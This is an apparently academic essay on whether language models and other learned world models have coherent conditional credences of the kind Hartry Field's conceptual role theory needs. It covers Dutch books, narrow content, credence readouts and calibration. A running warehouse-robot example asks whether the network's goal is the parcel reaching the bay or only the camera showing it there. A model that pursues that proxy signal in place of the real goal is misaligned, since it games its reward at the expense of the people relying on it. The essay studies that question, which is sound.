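# Do learned neural world models have coherent conditional credences, and do their goal concepts need them?

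## Field's theory of conceptual role and the credences it requires

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories that say a representation, such as a word or thought, gets its meaning, wholly or in part, from its role in the thinker's mental life: which perceptions prompt it, what the thinker infers from it, and which decisions it affects. The idea grew out of the older view that a word's meaning is its use in communication. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes it as extending that view to the uses of a symbol inside a brain or a computer.

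In 1977 the philosopher Hartry Field gave the theory a mathematical form in his paper "Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role". In Field's account, a sentence's role consists of how strongly the thinker believes it on the supposition that another sentence is true, for every other sentence the thinker could suppose.

Artificial neural networks are an obvious place to apply the proposal, since many of them compute probabilities. A language model, for example, learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment by computing a probability for every candidate. Other networks predict the next frame of a video, the next position in a game or the effect of a robot's movement. A trained network's learned world model is the part that predicts the present or future state of its environment. Some of these networks also pursue goals, and we would like to know exactly what those goals are. On Field's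 theory, the network's conditional probabilities provide the internal half of the answer. But the theory requires these probabilities to form one consistent set, and it is far from obvious that training produces one.

### Credence, coherence and the Dutch book theorem

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Swanson, in *Probability in Philosophy of Language*, gives the example of a fair raffle with a hundred tickets, four of which Bob bought. Someone who knows this but has not heard the result should have a credence of 0.04 that Bob won. The credence describes that person's information, so it can be 0.04 even after the draw, when Bob has either won or lost. A credence also does not have to be put into words. Titelbaum points out that degrees of confidence may exist, and be useful in philosophy,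 even if talk of "probability" rarely or never expresses them.

A conditional credence is the credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The notation is P(A|C), for the credence in A supposing C. Say that Bob's tickets bear the numbers 1 to 4, and suppose that the winning number is 10 or lower. Four of the ten numbers still in play are Bob's, so the credence that he won, on that supposition, is 0.4. The usual definition gives the same answer by division:

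P(A|C) = P(A and C) / P(C) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4

The division makes sense only where P(C) is greater than zero, a restriction that turns out to matter a good deal for Field.

David Lewis proved that a thinker's credence in the sentence "if C, then A", or in any other sentence, cannot in general equal P(A|C). Swanson gives a short form of the proof. It assumes that the credence in "if C, then A" always equals P(A|C), including under any further supposition. If the thinker supposes that A is true, the credence in the "if" sentence is P(A|C and A), which is 1. If the thinker supposes that A is false, it is 0. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 1 × P(A) + 0 × P(not-A), which is P(A), so P(A|C) would have to equal P(A). In the raffle, 0.4 would have to equal 0.04. Some philosophers reject one of the proof's assumptions, but a thinker's confidence in an "if" sentence is still not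 a reliable guide to the corresponding conditional credence. To find that credence, one must either have the thinker suppose C and then judge A, or divide P(A and C) by P(C).

The axioms of probability constrain how credences in related propositions fit together. Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, states three of them. No credence is negative. A logical truth has credence 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. A set of credences is coherent when it agrees with the axioms, so that one probability distribution fits the whole set. In the raffle, Bob either won or did not, so the credences in those two propositions must add up to 1. Credences of 0.04 that he won and 0.96 that he did not meet this requirement, but 0.04 and 0.90 are incoherent. For conditional credences, coherence also requires the division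 rule. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, uses the term "static coherence" for the axioms together with that rule.

The best-known reason to avoid incoherent credences comes from the Dutch book theorem, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. An agent with credence x in a proposition is taken to be willing to buy or sell, for x euros, a slip that pays one euro if the proposition is true. The person with credences of 0.04 and 0.90 will therefore sell a slip on each outcome for a total of 0.94 euros, then owe one euro whatever the result of the draw, losing 0.06 euros. A set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee the agent a loss is called a Dutch book. The theorem states that every violation of the axioms exposes an agent to a Dutch book. Conversely, no finite set of fair bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose credences are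 coherent.

The same trap works on conditional credences, which Field's theory needs. Suppose a thinker has credence 0.04 that Bob won, 0.10 that the winning number is 10 or lower, and 0.6 that Bob won if the number is 10 or lower. That last credence should be 0.4. The thinker makes three bets, each fair by these credences. The first is to buy, for 0.60 euros, a slip that pays one euro if Bob won and refunds the price if the number is above 10. The second is to sell, for 0.04 euros, a slip that pays one euro if Bob won. The third is to buy, for 0.06 euros, a slip that pays 0.60 euros if the number is 10 or lower.

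| Outcome | Conditional bet, bought | Bet on Bob, sold | Bet on "10 or lower", bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob won | +0.40 | −0.96 | +0.54 | −0.02 |
| Another number up to 10 won | −0.60 | +0.04 | +0.54 | −0.02 |
| A number above 10 won | 0 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Even if the thinker never gambles, the bets express a conflict among its credences as a sum of money, which can serve as a measure of how bad the conflict is.

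### Narrow content and goal concepts

Field meant conditional credences to capture only the part of meaning that is inside the thinker. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* is a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam that shows why philosophers divide meaning in this way. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knows the chemistry of water. Twin Earth is a distant planet identical to Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has the microstructure XYZ instead of H2O. Twin Oscar, who lives there, is an exact duplicate of Oscar if we ignore the water in their bodies. Oscar's thoughts about what he calls "water" are about H2O, and Twin Oscar's are about XYZ, so the contents of their thoughts differ in one respect. They agree in another, because the two men draw the same inferences and act in the same way. Narrow content is the part they share,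 which any exact duplicate of a thinker must also have, whatever the duplicate's surroundings.

Philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists. Tyler Burge and others hold that nearly all content depends on the thinker's physical and social environment, and they see little use for a narrow kind. Jerry Fodor once accused Ned Block, who defends narrow content, of a "fallacy of subtraction", the mistake of assuming that meaning minus its relation to the world is still meaning. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Block replies by claiming only that the internal part is one determinant of meaning, and he argues that it is worth including because it helps explain behaviour. When Block and his twin each think that their trousers are on fire and that a pool of "water" lies ahead, both jump, and the common part of what they think helps explain why. This modest claim is enough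 for neural networks, which can have actual duplicates. An engineer can run one copy of a network in a real warehouse and an identical copy in a simulation of it. The two copies act on different objects, but any narrow content they have is the same.

The division applies to aims as well as beliefs, because desires and intentions also have contents. A goal concept is the internal representation of what a system is trying to bring about. Suppose the warehouse network controls a robot and was rewarded in training whenever a camera showed the parcel at the loading bay. The network might aim at the parcel's being at the bay (G) or at the camera's showing it there (S). The narrow role of the goal concept is the part of its role that depends only on what is inside the network, and on Field's theory this part consists of conditional credences. If the network's credences distinguish G from S under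 some supposition, the network has two concepts, and one can then ask which of them guides its choices. If they never do, nothing in the network's narrow content separates the two goals.

### The 1977 definition

Block gives a close account of Field's proposal, which he regards as the one precise version of a theory in which meaning has both an internal and an external component. Two sentences have the same conceptual role, in Block's summary, when they have "the same conditional probability with respect to every other sentence." In symbols, for a thinker whose credences are P, sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if

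P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

The external component is reference, which connects words with things in the world and so settles what would make a sentence true.

Block's sentences "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" are true in the same circumstances, because both names refer to the same Roman, but they can differ in conceptual role. Suppose a student does not know that the names refer to the same person, and let C be "Tully never spoke in public". The student's credence in "Tully orates" given C is close to 0, while the credence in "Cicero orates" given C may stay at 0.9. The sentences have the same role for the student only if these two credences are equal for every choice of C, so one difference is enough to make the roles different.

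The definition compares two sentences within a single function P, so it tests for synonymy only within one thinker. Extending it to two thinkers would require a way of pairing their sentences, which P does not supply. Block notes a similar limit when he considers distinguishing "cat" from "dog" by the fact that "is a cat" rules out "is a dog". He says this yields synonymy within a person at best, and cites Field's 1978 work for the point. The definition therefore cannot by itself show that a network means by "harm" what its designers mean by it. It can, however, settle the question about the parcel and the camera, since G and S belong to the same network.

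If P(A|C) in the definition is merely a ratio of unconditional probabilities, all the sentences a person is certain of would have the same conceptual role. Suppose someone is certain that 7 is prime and that Paris is in France. Both sentences have a credence of 1 on every supposition whose own credence is above zero, so the definition could not distinguish their roles. Sentences with a credence of zero would also share a single role. The remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic and let it have values even where the condition has probability zero. The person can then suppose that France has ceded Paris to Belgium, to which they give a credence of zero, and on that supposition "7 is prime" keeps its credence of 1 while "Paris is in France" falls to 0.

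Systems of this kind existed before Field wrote. Stalnaker's *Probability and Conditionals* (1970) begins with the ratio and then extends the calculus to conditions of zero probability. Leblanc and Morgan discuss Karl Popper's two-place functions, which take a proposition and a condition as arguments. Leblanc even allowed contradictory conditions, as long as every sentence has probability 1 on them. This doesn't affect Field's definition, because a condition on which every sentence has the same probability can't distinguish one sentence from another. Hajek (2014) lists Field with Leblanc and Harper among the few who offer a semantics for classical logic that starts from probability instead of truth, the standard starting point.

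It is also unclear whether these probabilities describe how a thinker should reason or how thinkers actually do. Dietz presents conceptual roles, in the spirit of Field's early work, as constraints on what counts as a reasonable distribution of degrees of belief. Block takes Field to mean something causal, the effects that new evidence actually has on a thinker's degrees of belief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* also counts Field among the naturalists about conceptual role rather than the normativists. Block sees problems with both approaches and does not choose between them. He cites Gilbert Harman's calculation that a thinker who updates on thirty pieces of evidence would have to keep track of about a billion conditional probabilities (there are 2³⁰ ways of selecting from thirty items), which no human being does. An account of ideal reasoning would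 be very remote from how people reason, but an account that closely follows actual practice would have to include the gambler's fallacy in what people mean by their words.

The choice is more limited for a trained network, because narrow role has to depend on what is inside the system, which excludes any rule of good reasoning that no state of the network reflects. An interpreter can still idealise, as physicists do when they leave out friction, but must derive the ideal credences from the network's actual states by a stated procedure, or the coherence will come from the interpreter rather than the network.

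Block does not adopt Field's account, partly because reasoners also invent hypotheses, sometimes with ideas they did not have before, and a rule for redistributing credence over a stock of sentences does not explain how a new sentence gets into the stock. This objection seems right, and it matters for learning systems in particular, because it means the theory can at most give the role of a concept among the representations that a system already has. Harman had raised a different objection, that a thinker of Field's sort never changes its mind but only moves from a degree of belief of, say, 0.67 to one of 0.52. Block is not persuaded, because for a thinker with degrees of belief, such a move is a change of mind. A separate worry is that Field's standard for sameness of role is so demanding that it will hardly ever be met exactly, which raises the question of whether similar roles are enough.

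### What coherence contributes

As written, the definition requires a comparison at every C. Even five logically independent sentences can be true or false in 32 combinations, so "and", "or" and "not" can combine them into 2³², or roughly 4.3 billion, sentences of which no two are logically equivalent. If the thinker is coherent, two of the comparisons make the rest unnecessary.

Suppose that A and B have the same role. If C is A, then since P(A|A) = 1, the definition requires P(B|A) = 1. If C is B, then since P(B|B) = 1, it requires P(A|B) = 1. So if two sentences have the same role, each is certain on the supposition of the other.

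The more useful direction is the reverse one. Suppose that P is coherent, that A and B both have positive probability, and that P(B|A) = P(A|B) = 1. Then there is no probability left for the cases in which A and B differ:

P(A and not-B) = P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)) = 0

P(B and not-A) = P(B) × (1 − P(A|B)) = 0

For any C with positive probability, additivity makes P(A and C) the sum of P(A and B and C) and P(A and not-B and C). The second term is 0 because it cannot exceed P(A and not-B), which is 0. Hence P(A and C) = P(A and B and C). The same steps applied to B give P(B and C) = P(A and B and C), so P(A and C) = P(B and C). Dividing both sides by P(C) gives P(A|C) = P(B|C). The two checks therefore establish this equality for every C with positive probability.

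Coherence also makes two readings of Block's phrase "with respect to every other sentence" equivalent, provided the sentences have positive probability. The other sentence might be the supposition, as in the formula above, or the thing judged, in which case sameness of role would require P(C|A) = P(C|B) for every C. The second reading, like the first, gives P(A|B) = P(B|A) = 1 when A and then B are substituted for C, and these two equalities imply all those that either reading requires.

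None of this holds for an arbitrary collection of numbers. Suppose an experimenter gets P(S|G) = P(G|S) = 1 from a network, but also gets 0.8 for G and 0.5 for S given that the warehouse lights are off. If all three propositions have positive credence, no probability distribution fits these values, because the first two require G and S to be equally probable given that the lights are off. Field's definition still applies, since it only compares numbers, and by that definition the roles of G and S differ. But without coherence, even a thousand conditions under which two concepts agree give no information about the next, so anyone who wants to know whether the concepts are the same has to check every condition separately. An incoherent function may also give P(G|C) different values when C is worded as "the lights are off" and as "it is not the case that the lights are on", which a coherent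 function cannot do. The conceptual role would then depend more on the wording of the conditions than on their meaning.

The two-check result does not cover conditions of zero probability. Suppose the warehouse network gives zero credence to anyone hanging a photograph of a parcel in front of the camera. It may then be certain of G given S and of S given G. But if its conditional credences are basic, as Popper treats them, it may still have credence 0 in G and 1 in S on the supposition that the photograph is there. G and S would then have different conceptual roles by Field's definition, and neither check would detect the difference.

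### Four demands on a trained network

A network has conceptual roles of Field's kind only if it meets four demands. It must contain items that bear credences, and a single credence function must hold across the contexts in which the network operates. That function must obey the probability axioms and have values for the relevant conditions. A network could fail any one of these demands and still meet the others, and the evidence on them comes from different kinds of experiment.

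Field assigns credences to sentences. Block supposes that human thoughts are structured like sentences, and he moves freely between English and an internal language of thought because he assumes that a standard mechanism links their expressions. We have no such assumption for a network. The possible bearers of its credences include the sentences it writes, the strings to which it assigns a probability, and patterns of activity in its internal layers, and these need not agree. Some of the available numbers may not be credences at all. For example, the probability that "Paris" is the next word after "The capital of France is" concerns a text, and we need an argument to infer a degree of confidence about France from it.

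The theory requires a single credence function, which is easy to miss when the function is just written as P. If a network has one set of credences after a formal question and another after a casual one, it has two functions, and G and S may have the same role under one and different roles under the other, even if each function is coherent. Jeffrey applies static coherence separately to a thinker's old and new probabilities, so static coherence alone doesn't constrain how the new ones derive from the old. A change in credences isn't always a failure, though, because conditionalising on new evidence never gives synonyms different roles. A thinker who conditionalises on E replaces each credence P(A) with P(A|E), so the new credence in A given C equals the old P(A|C and E). If A and B were equally probable given every condition beforehand, they were equally probable given "C and E", so they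 are still equally probable given C. When a mere change of phrasing gives synonyms different roles, the network either had no single function to begin with or took the phrasing as evidence about the world, and telling these apart takes care.

Field later gave up one of the axioms. In his work on vagueness, as Dietz reconstructs it, a thinker who regards it as indefinite whether Alfred is bald may have credences in "Alfred is bald" and "Alfred is not bald" that sum to less than 1. The model adapts a calculus by Glenn Shafer, which allows belief to rest on a disjunction without being divided between the disjuncts. For example, a thinker might put a third of their belief on each of two possibilities and the last third on "one or the other", so that the credences in the two sum to only two thirds. For Field, the shortfall is the degree to which the thinker regards the matter as indefinite. Dietz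 doubts that any plausible account of belief supports these functions, and he shows that they depart from the classical axioms exactly when the thinker treats some sentence as less than fully definite. Still, the example is a reason not to score every shortfall in a network's numbers as a mistake, particularly where the question was vague. But even in Shafer's calculus, the credences in a sentence and its negation cannot sum to more than 1, so a network that gives 0.7 to each violates that calculus too.

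The last demand is that the credences cover the relevant suppositions, and it is hard to say which ones are relevant. People have definite views about what would follow from things they do not expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone who thinks the Republicans will lose an election and rejects the idea that, if they win, they will double income tax. Such views guide action when the unexpected happens, and much planning would be impossible without them. A network may have had little occasion in training to form views about unlikely suppositions, though it will still output a number if someone asks. Yet unlikely suppositions are often the ones that matter for a goal concept. In the warehouse network's training, the parcel was at the bay nearly every time the camera showed it there, so the network will have almost equal credences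 in G and S on every ordinary supposition. Those credences could differ on the supposition of a broken camera, a photograph, or a second parcel of the same shape. If the network has no settled conditional credences for those cases, its narrow role does not determine whether it represents its goal as the parcel's being at the bay or as the camera's showing it there.

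## Which numbers in a language model could be its credences

A language model computes thousands of probabilities for every word it writes. It might still fail to meet Field's first demand, because numbers that measure its confidence that something is the case are harder to find.

### Probabilities of texts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the computation. The network turns each input token into a list of numbers, revises the lists through a series of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A last step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. To generate text, a program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the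 network again.

The chain rule of probability multiplies these numbers into a probability for a whole text:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂|t₁) × … × P(tₙ|t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "Who directed Fight Club?" a model gives "David" a probability of 0.8, and that after "David" it gives "Fincher" 0.95. The answer "David Fincher" then has a probability of 0.76, and the remaining 0.04 goes to other answers that begin with "David". Since the next-token probabilities sum to 1 at every step, the probability of a string equals the total probability of its one-token extensions, so nobody could make a Dutch book against the model with bets on which text comes next.

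A language model does have a coherent probability function, but it is a function over strings. Suppose a story has reached the words "The old sailor told the children that", and the model gives "the Moon is cheese" a probability of 0.02, "the Moon is all cheese" 0.01 and "the Moon is rock" 0.001. The first two strings mean much the same thing, but more probability for one leaves less for the other, because the story can continue in only one of the two ways. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of the cheese claim would give the probability that the sailor tells the children the Moon is cheese, not a credence about the Moon. That probability can be high even in a network with excellent information about the Moon. A string's probability also depends on its length. A fifty-word passage in which each word has a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.000014, however well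 established the facts in it are.

One could still treat these numbers as credences about text. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to a model mean more than credences about text, because those researchers also attribute to it credences about film directors and capital cities.

### Four readouts

A readout is a method of getting a probability out of a model. The simplest is to ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and record the reply, say 75%. This assumes that something links the network's confidence to the number it writes. Keeling and Street point out that the reply is a random draw, so a single report might easily have been different. The network also learned from human writing, so it may imitate how people talk about their confidence without having any confidence of its own.

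A researcher can instead ask the model a hundred times who directed the film. If 95 of the answers are "David Fincher", the model's credence that he directed it is supposedly 0.95. This method assumes that the model gives each answer in proportion to its confidence in it. People don't answer questions this way, since someone who is 70% sure that it was Fincher will name him every time. Keeling and Street allow that the frequencies might reveal credences under the right conditions, but they know of no mechanism that would ensure this.

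The frequencies also depend on settings that the user chooses. Temperature, for example, divides the logits before they become probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at a temperature of 1, then "Yes" rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at a temperature of 2. Another common setting limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this model would answer "Yes" every time. The network is the same in all these cases, so its credences should be too. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training.

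The third readout is the probability of the token "Yes" after a question, or of "True" after a statement. Under the settings Keeling and Street suggest, the frequency of a one-token answer converges on this probability, so the second and third readouts agree given enough samples. They can differ if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the text before the answer then varies between samples. A stated number, such as "75%", can differ from both because the model gives it in reply to a different prompt, and nothing in the network's design makes the two replies match.

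A probe is a separate, usually small, model that takes some of the network's internal activations, rather than its output, and predicts whether the sentence being processed is true. Treating this prediction as the network's credence assumes that the activations encode truth and that the probe detects truth rather than something correlated with it. Even if both assumptions hold, an output of 0.8 may reflect the probe's uncertainty about the activations without any corresponding uncertainty in the network.

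### Do the readouts measure anything?

One of Keeling and Street's three claims, the semantic one, is that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally. These researchers support their attributions with measurements, and many say they want honest models. A model could achieve perfect calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person, and researchers who worry about this must think that the model's own confidence is something beyond calibration. Keeling and Street seem right about what researchers mean, though the researchers could all be wrong to attribute credences to models.

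The metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street mean real internal states that help cause behaviour, not the credences that economists construct from an agent's choices. The best argument for them would be that they explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by typing commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes that predict truth better than chance show that the activations carry information about truth. But desires that happened to correlate with the truth would also carry this information, and the network might mark sentences as true or false without any degrees in between. That last possibility is a problem for Field's definition, because there would be only zeros and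 ones to compare.

Their epistemic claim is that the readouts may be unreliable even if the credences exist. They look for a principle for deriving credences in propositions from token probabilities. The probability of "Yes" is too low to serve as the credence, because the model might also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens still isn't enough, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for agreement and denial add up to less than 1. The natural fix is to divide the probability of agreement by the combined probability of agreement and denial.

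### Credence as a share of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend that formula as a definition of a model's credence. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that assent, and ds(p) the total for all replies that dissent:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

With 0.6 for assent and 0.2 for dissent, the credence is 0.75.

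Keeling and Street reject the formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p, and they see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.7 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies on purpose, because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, and a definition that counted the hedges would partly settle this in advance. This is a fair reason, but it means that a credence can depend on a small share of the probability. A model with 0.06 for "Yes", 0.02 for "No" and 0.8 for "probably" also gets a credence of 0.75, which the formula calculates from only 8% of the probability.

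Keeling and Street also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities. The definition makes the credence unique by fixing one form of question, but that choice still needs to be justified. Field's theory solves part of the problem by letting differently worded sentences have different credences. But it doesn't allow a single sentence to have two credences depending on how someone asks about it.

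The definition does not guarantee coherence, since assent to not-p need not equal dissent from p. This is an advantage, because it lets us test for coherence. Hofweber and colleagues then argue that a model which aims at truth ought to be coherent. They rely on James Joyce's 1998 theorem that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens. Inaccuracy here is the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). In the raffle, the credences 0.04 that Bob won and 0.90 that he did not are incoherent. The coherent pair 0.07 and 0.93 has a lower score in either case, 1.7298 rather than 1.7316 if he won and 0.0098 rather than 0.0116 if he lost.

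Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model aims at truth depends on its training. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not. The internal states of a network trained only to predict text are defective if they predict badly, and a false but simple picture of the world might predict text very well. So even if these states represent the world, Hofweber and colleagues do not count them as beliefs. They think the states can become beliefs if further training rewards truthfulness, if a camera connects the network to its surroundings, or if its designers select the training text for truth. They admit that human raters actually reward what the raters believe to be true.

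In reply to arguments of this kind, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, distinguish a system's goal from the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things. A further difficulty arises if we want credences to fill a narrow role, which cannot differ between duplicates. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, text can produce beliefs if it is true by design but not if it is true by accident. Two networks with identical weights could therefore differ in whether they have any beliefs, because their designers had different purposes. Someone who accepts this account would have to say that only the pattern among a network's credences is internal, and that whether it has credences at all depends on its history.

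### Standards for an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the network, because researchers can't pay a language model for an honest forecast but can inspect and alter any of its activations. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a network can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the representation be mostly right on questions whose answers we expect the network to have learned. Coherence requires that it approximately satisfy the probability axioms, give the same result for paraphrases, and cover logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The last standard, use, requires that the network rely on the representation to produce its output,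 in the way a person relies on a belief.

Training a probe for accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell developed on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had evidently found a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a standard, because a measure of whether most Westerners believe a sentence could pass many of the same tests as a measure of whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak evidence against a uniform representation: Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern of activation separating true from false differed even between affirmative and negated statements about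 cities.

Field's first demand depends most on whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Hofweber and colleagues remark that one can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow has no knowledge of it. A probe could likewise extract information that doesn't affect what the network does. To test this, a researcher can change the activations that supposedly encode truth and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine reversing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry". If the network then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain, it was using that representation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly examines whether a model's explanations have any connection with the structure of its behaviour.

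The coherence standard is less suited to Field's question because it makes obeying the axioms part of having beliefs. A network with many incoherent credences would count as having something less than beliefs, when we want to say that it meets the first demand and fails a later one. The standard's requirement to cover logical combinations is still useful, because a probe that works on "A and C" as well as on C supplies both parts of the ratio for the conditional credence in A given C, without making the network suppose C.

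### One quantity behind many answers

The readouts might also all be imperfect measurements of the same thing. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave a language model 16 different prompts about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Their statistical model assigns each case one hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and uses that number to predict all 16 answers.

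Without a further restriction, any behaviour would pass the test, because a single real number can encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the chance of a given decision to change in only one direction as the hidden number rises. They estimated the number from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the actual answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, but they were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Stated probabilities measured the hidden number relatively well, especially in capable models, and better than Keeling and Street's doubts about them would suggest.

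This is the best evidence here that capable models meet the first demand, at least if we allow implicit credences, which an interpreter infers from behaviour. Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a single state inside the network, and this evidence does not show that the hidden number corresponds to one. It also does not show coherence, because each case concerns a single yes-or-no question, and the number for "A and C" might still have no sensible relation to the number for C.

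It is also unclear what the believer is. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, then split the run into separate copies and asked each copy for its beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. The believer may therefore be the network together with the text it has processed so far. One set of weights could then support many believers, each with its own credences.

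### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, take a more direct route, from the probabilities of texts to meaning with no credences in between. They identify the meaning of a text, for a given model, with how likely the model makes every possible continuation of it. Two texts mean the same if all their continuations have equal scores. The score of a continuation t with m tokens after a text s is

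M(t|s) = P(t|s)^(1/m)

The exponent keeps long continuations from scoring low merely because they are long. To compare two sentences, Liu and colleagues sampled 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, scored every continuation after each of the two sentences, and averaged the differences between the log scores. With the model Falcon-7B, the results had an average correlation of 0.657 with human similarity ratings across seven datasets. Measuring only how likely one sentence is to follow the other gave 0.475.

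This theory closely resembles Field's, since both compare two sentences within one thinker by a whole profile of conditional probabilities. Equality of continuations looks like the second reading of Block's phrase, on which A and B have the same role if P(C|A) = P(C|B) for every C. If credence is defined as a share of assent, the first equality implies the second. Suppose that each continuation has the same probability after A as after B. The question "Is it the case that C?" is a continuation, and so is the same question followed by "Yes". Dividing the probability of the second by that of the first gives the probability of "Yes" given the question, so this is also the same after A and after B. The same holds for every other reply, so the credence in C is the same too. This assumes that placing a sentence in the text amounts to supposing it, which is doubtful if the text is a joke or a lie.

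Sentences that leave a network with the same credences can still have different likely continuations. For example, "He died" and "He passed away" might leave it with the same credence in everything, but gentler prose is more likely to follow the second. Liu and colleagues added a full stop to sentences that lacked one, because complete and incomplete sentences have different continuations. They also concede that, by their definition, a picture and its caption have different meanings for a model that accepts images, since the model tends to describe the picture but continues the caption in unpredictable ways.

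The text that follows a sentence is often not a consequence of it. After "A dog is barking", the text may continue with "Therefore, I can't sleep", but also with "The dog is brown". Liu and colleagues steered the continuations towards consequences by adding the words "This sentence implies" to each sentence. For another model, LLaMA-13B, this raised the measure's average correlation with human judgements of meaning from 0.653 to 0.778.

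The adjusted scores are also not probabilities. If a vocabulary had two tokens, each always with a probability of 0.5, the four possible two-token continuations would score 0.5 each and add up to 2. Using the unadjusted probabilities would restore coherence over strings, but not the shortcut by which two checks establish sameness of role. That shortcut relied on P(A|A) = 1, and ordinary texts rarely state a sentence twice in a row, so a good predictor of text will give A a low probability immediately after A.

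The main problem with using continuations to identify a goal concept is that they can differ even when the model's credences don't. Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot, and the model's credences in "the parcel is at the bay" and "the camera shows the parcel at the bay" agree on every supposition. On Field's theory, the two sentences then have the same role. But different text will tend to follow the second sentence because it mentions a camera, so the continuations would lead us to attribute two goal concepts to the model when its credences support only one.

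## How well model probabilities fit the axioms and the facts

Suppose that on each of twenty mornings, the language model that controls the warehouse robot gives one probability that the parcel is at the bay and another that it is somewhere else. The first probability is always 0.5, and the parcel is at the bay on ten of the mornings. The second is 0.8 on ten mornings, and the parcel is elsewhere on eight of those. It is 0.2 on the other ten, and the parcel is elsewhere on two of those. The model is perfectly calibrated because each probability matches how often the event happens when the model gives that probability. But its two probabilities are never coherent, because they add up to 1.3 or 0.7 every morning instead of 1.

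Forecasts that are coherent but not calibrated are easier to find. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's beliefs are coherent because a single probability distribution fits them all, but the forecasts are useless.

Field's theory requires coherence but not calibration. A network that is wrong about nearly everything could still have concepts, because narrow role is internal to the network. Even systematic exaggeration would do little harm. If a network outputs 0.9 whenever its credence is 0.7, and distorts every other credence by the same strictly increasing rule, then two sentences get equal numbers exactly when they have equal credences, and the definition depends only on equality. Calibration does bear on Field's first requirement, that the network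 contain credences at all, because a number that follows the facts about parcels is more plausibly a credence about parcels than a number that follows habits of writing.

### Calibration over meanings

Keeling and Street knew of no mechanism that would make the frequency of a model's sampled answers reveal its credences. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that would at least make those frequencies match how often the answers are right. It applies to base models, whose only training is to predict text. They sample 50 answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where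 its share is 70%.

Nothing in the training of a base model mentions meanings, but a failure of semantic calibration would leave an easy improvement unmade. Say that on some set of questions the largest group has a share of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down every wording in that group until the share is 0.6, and scale up everything else in proportion. Its training loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. The part of the loss that depends on the shares would fall:

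before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

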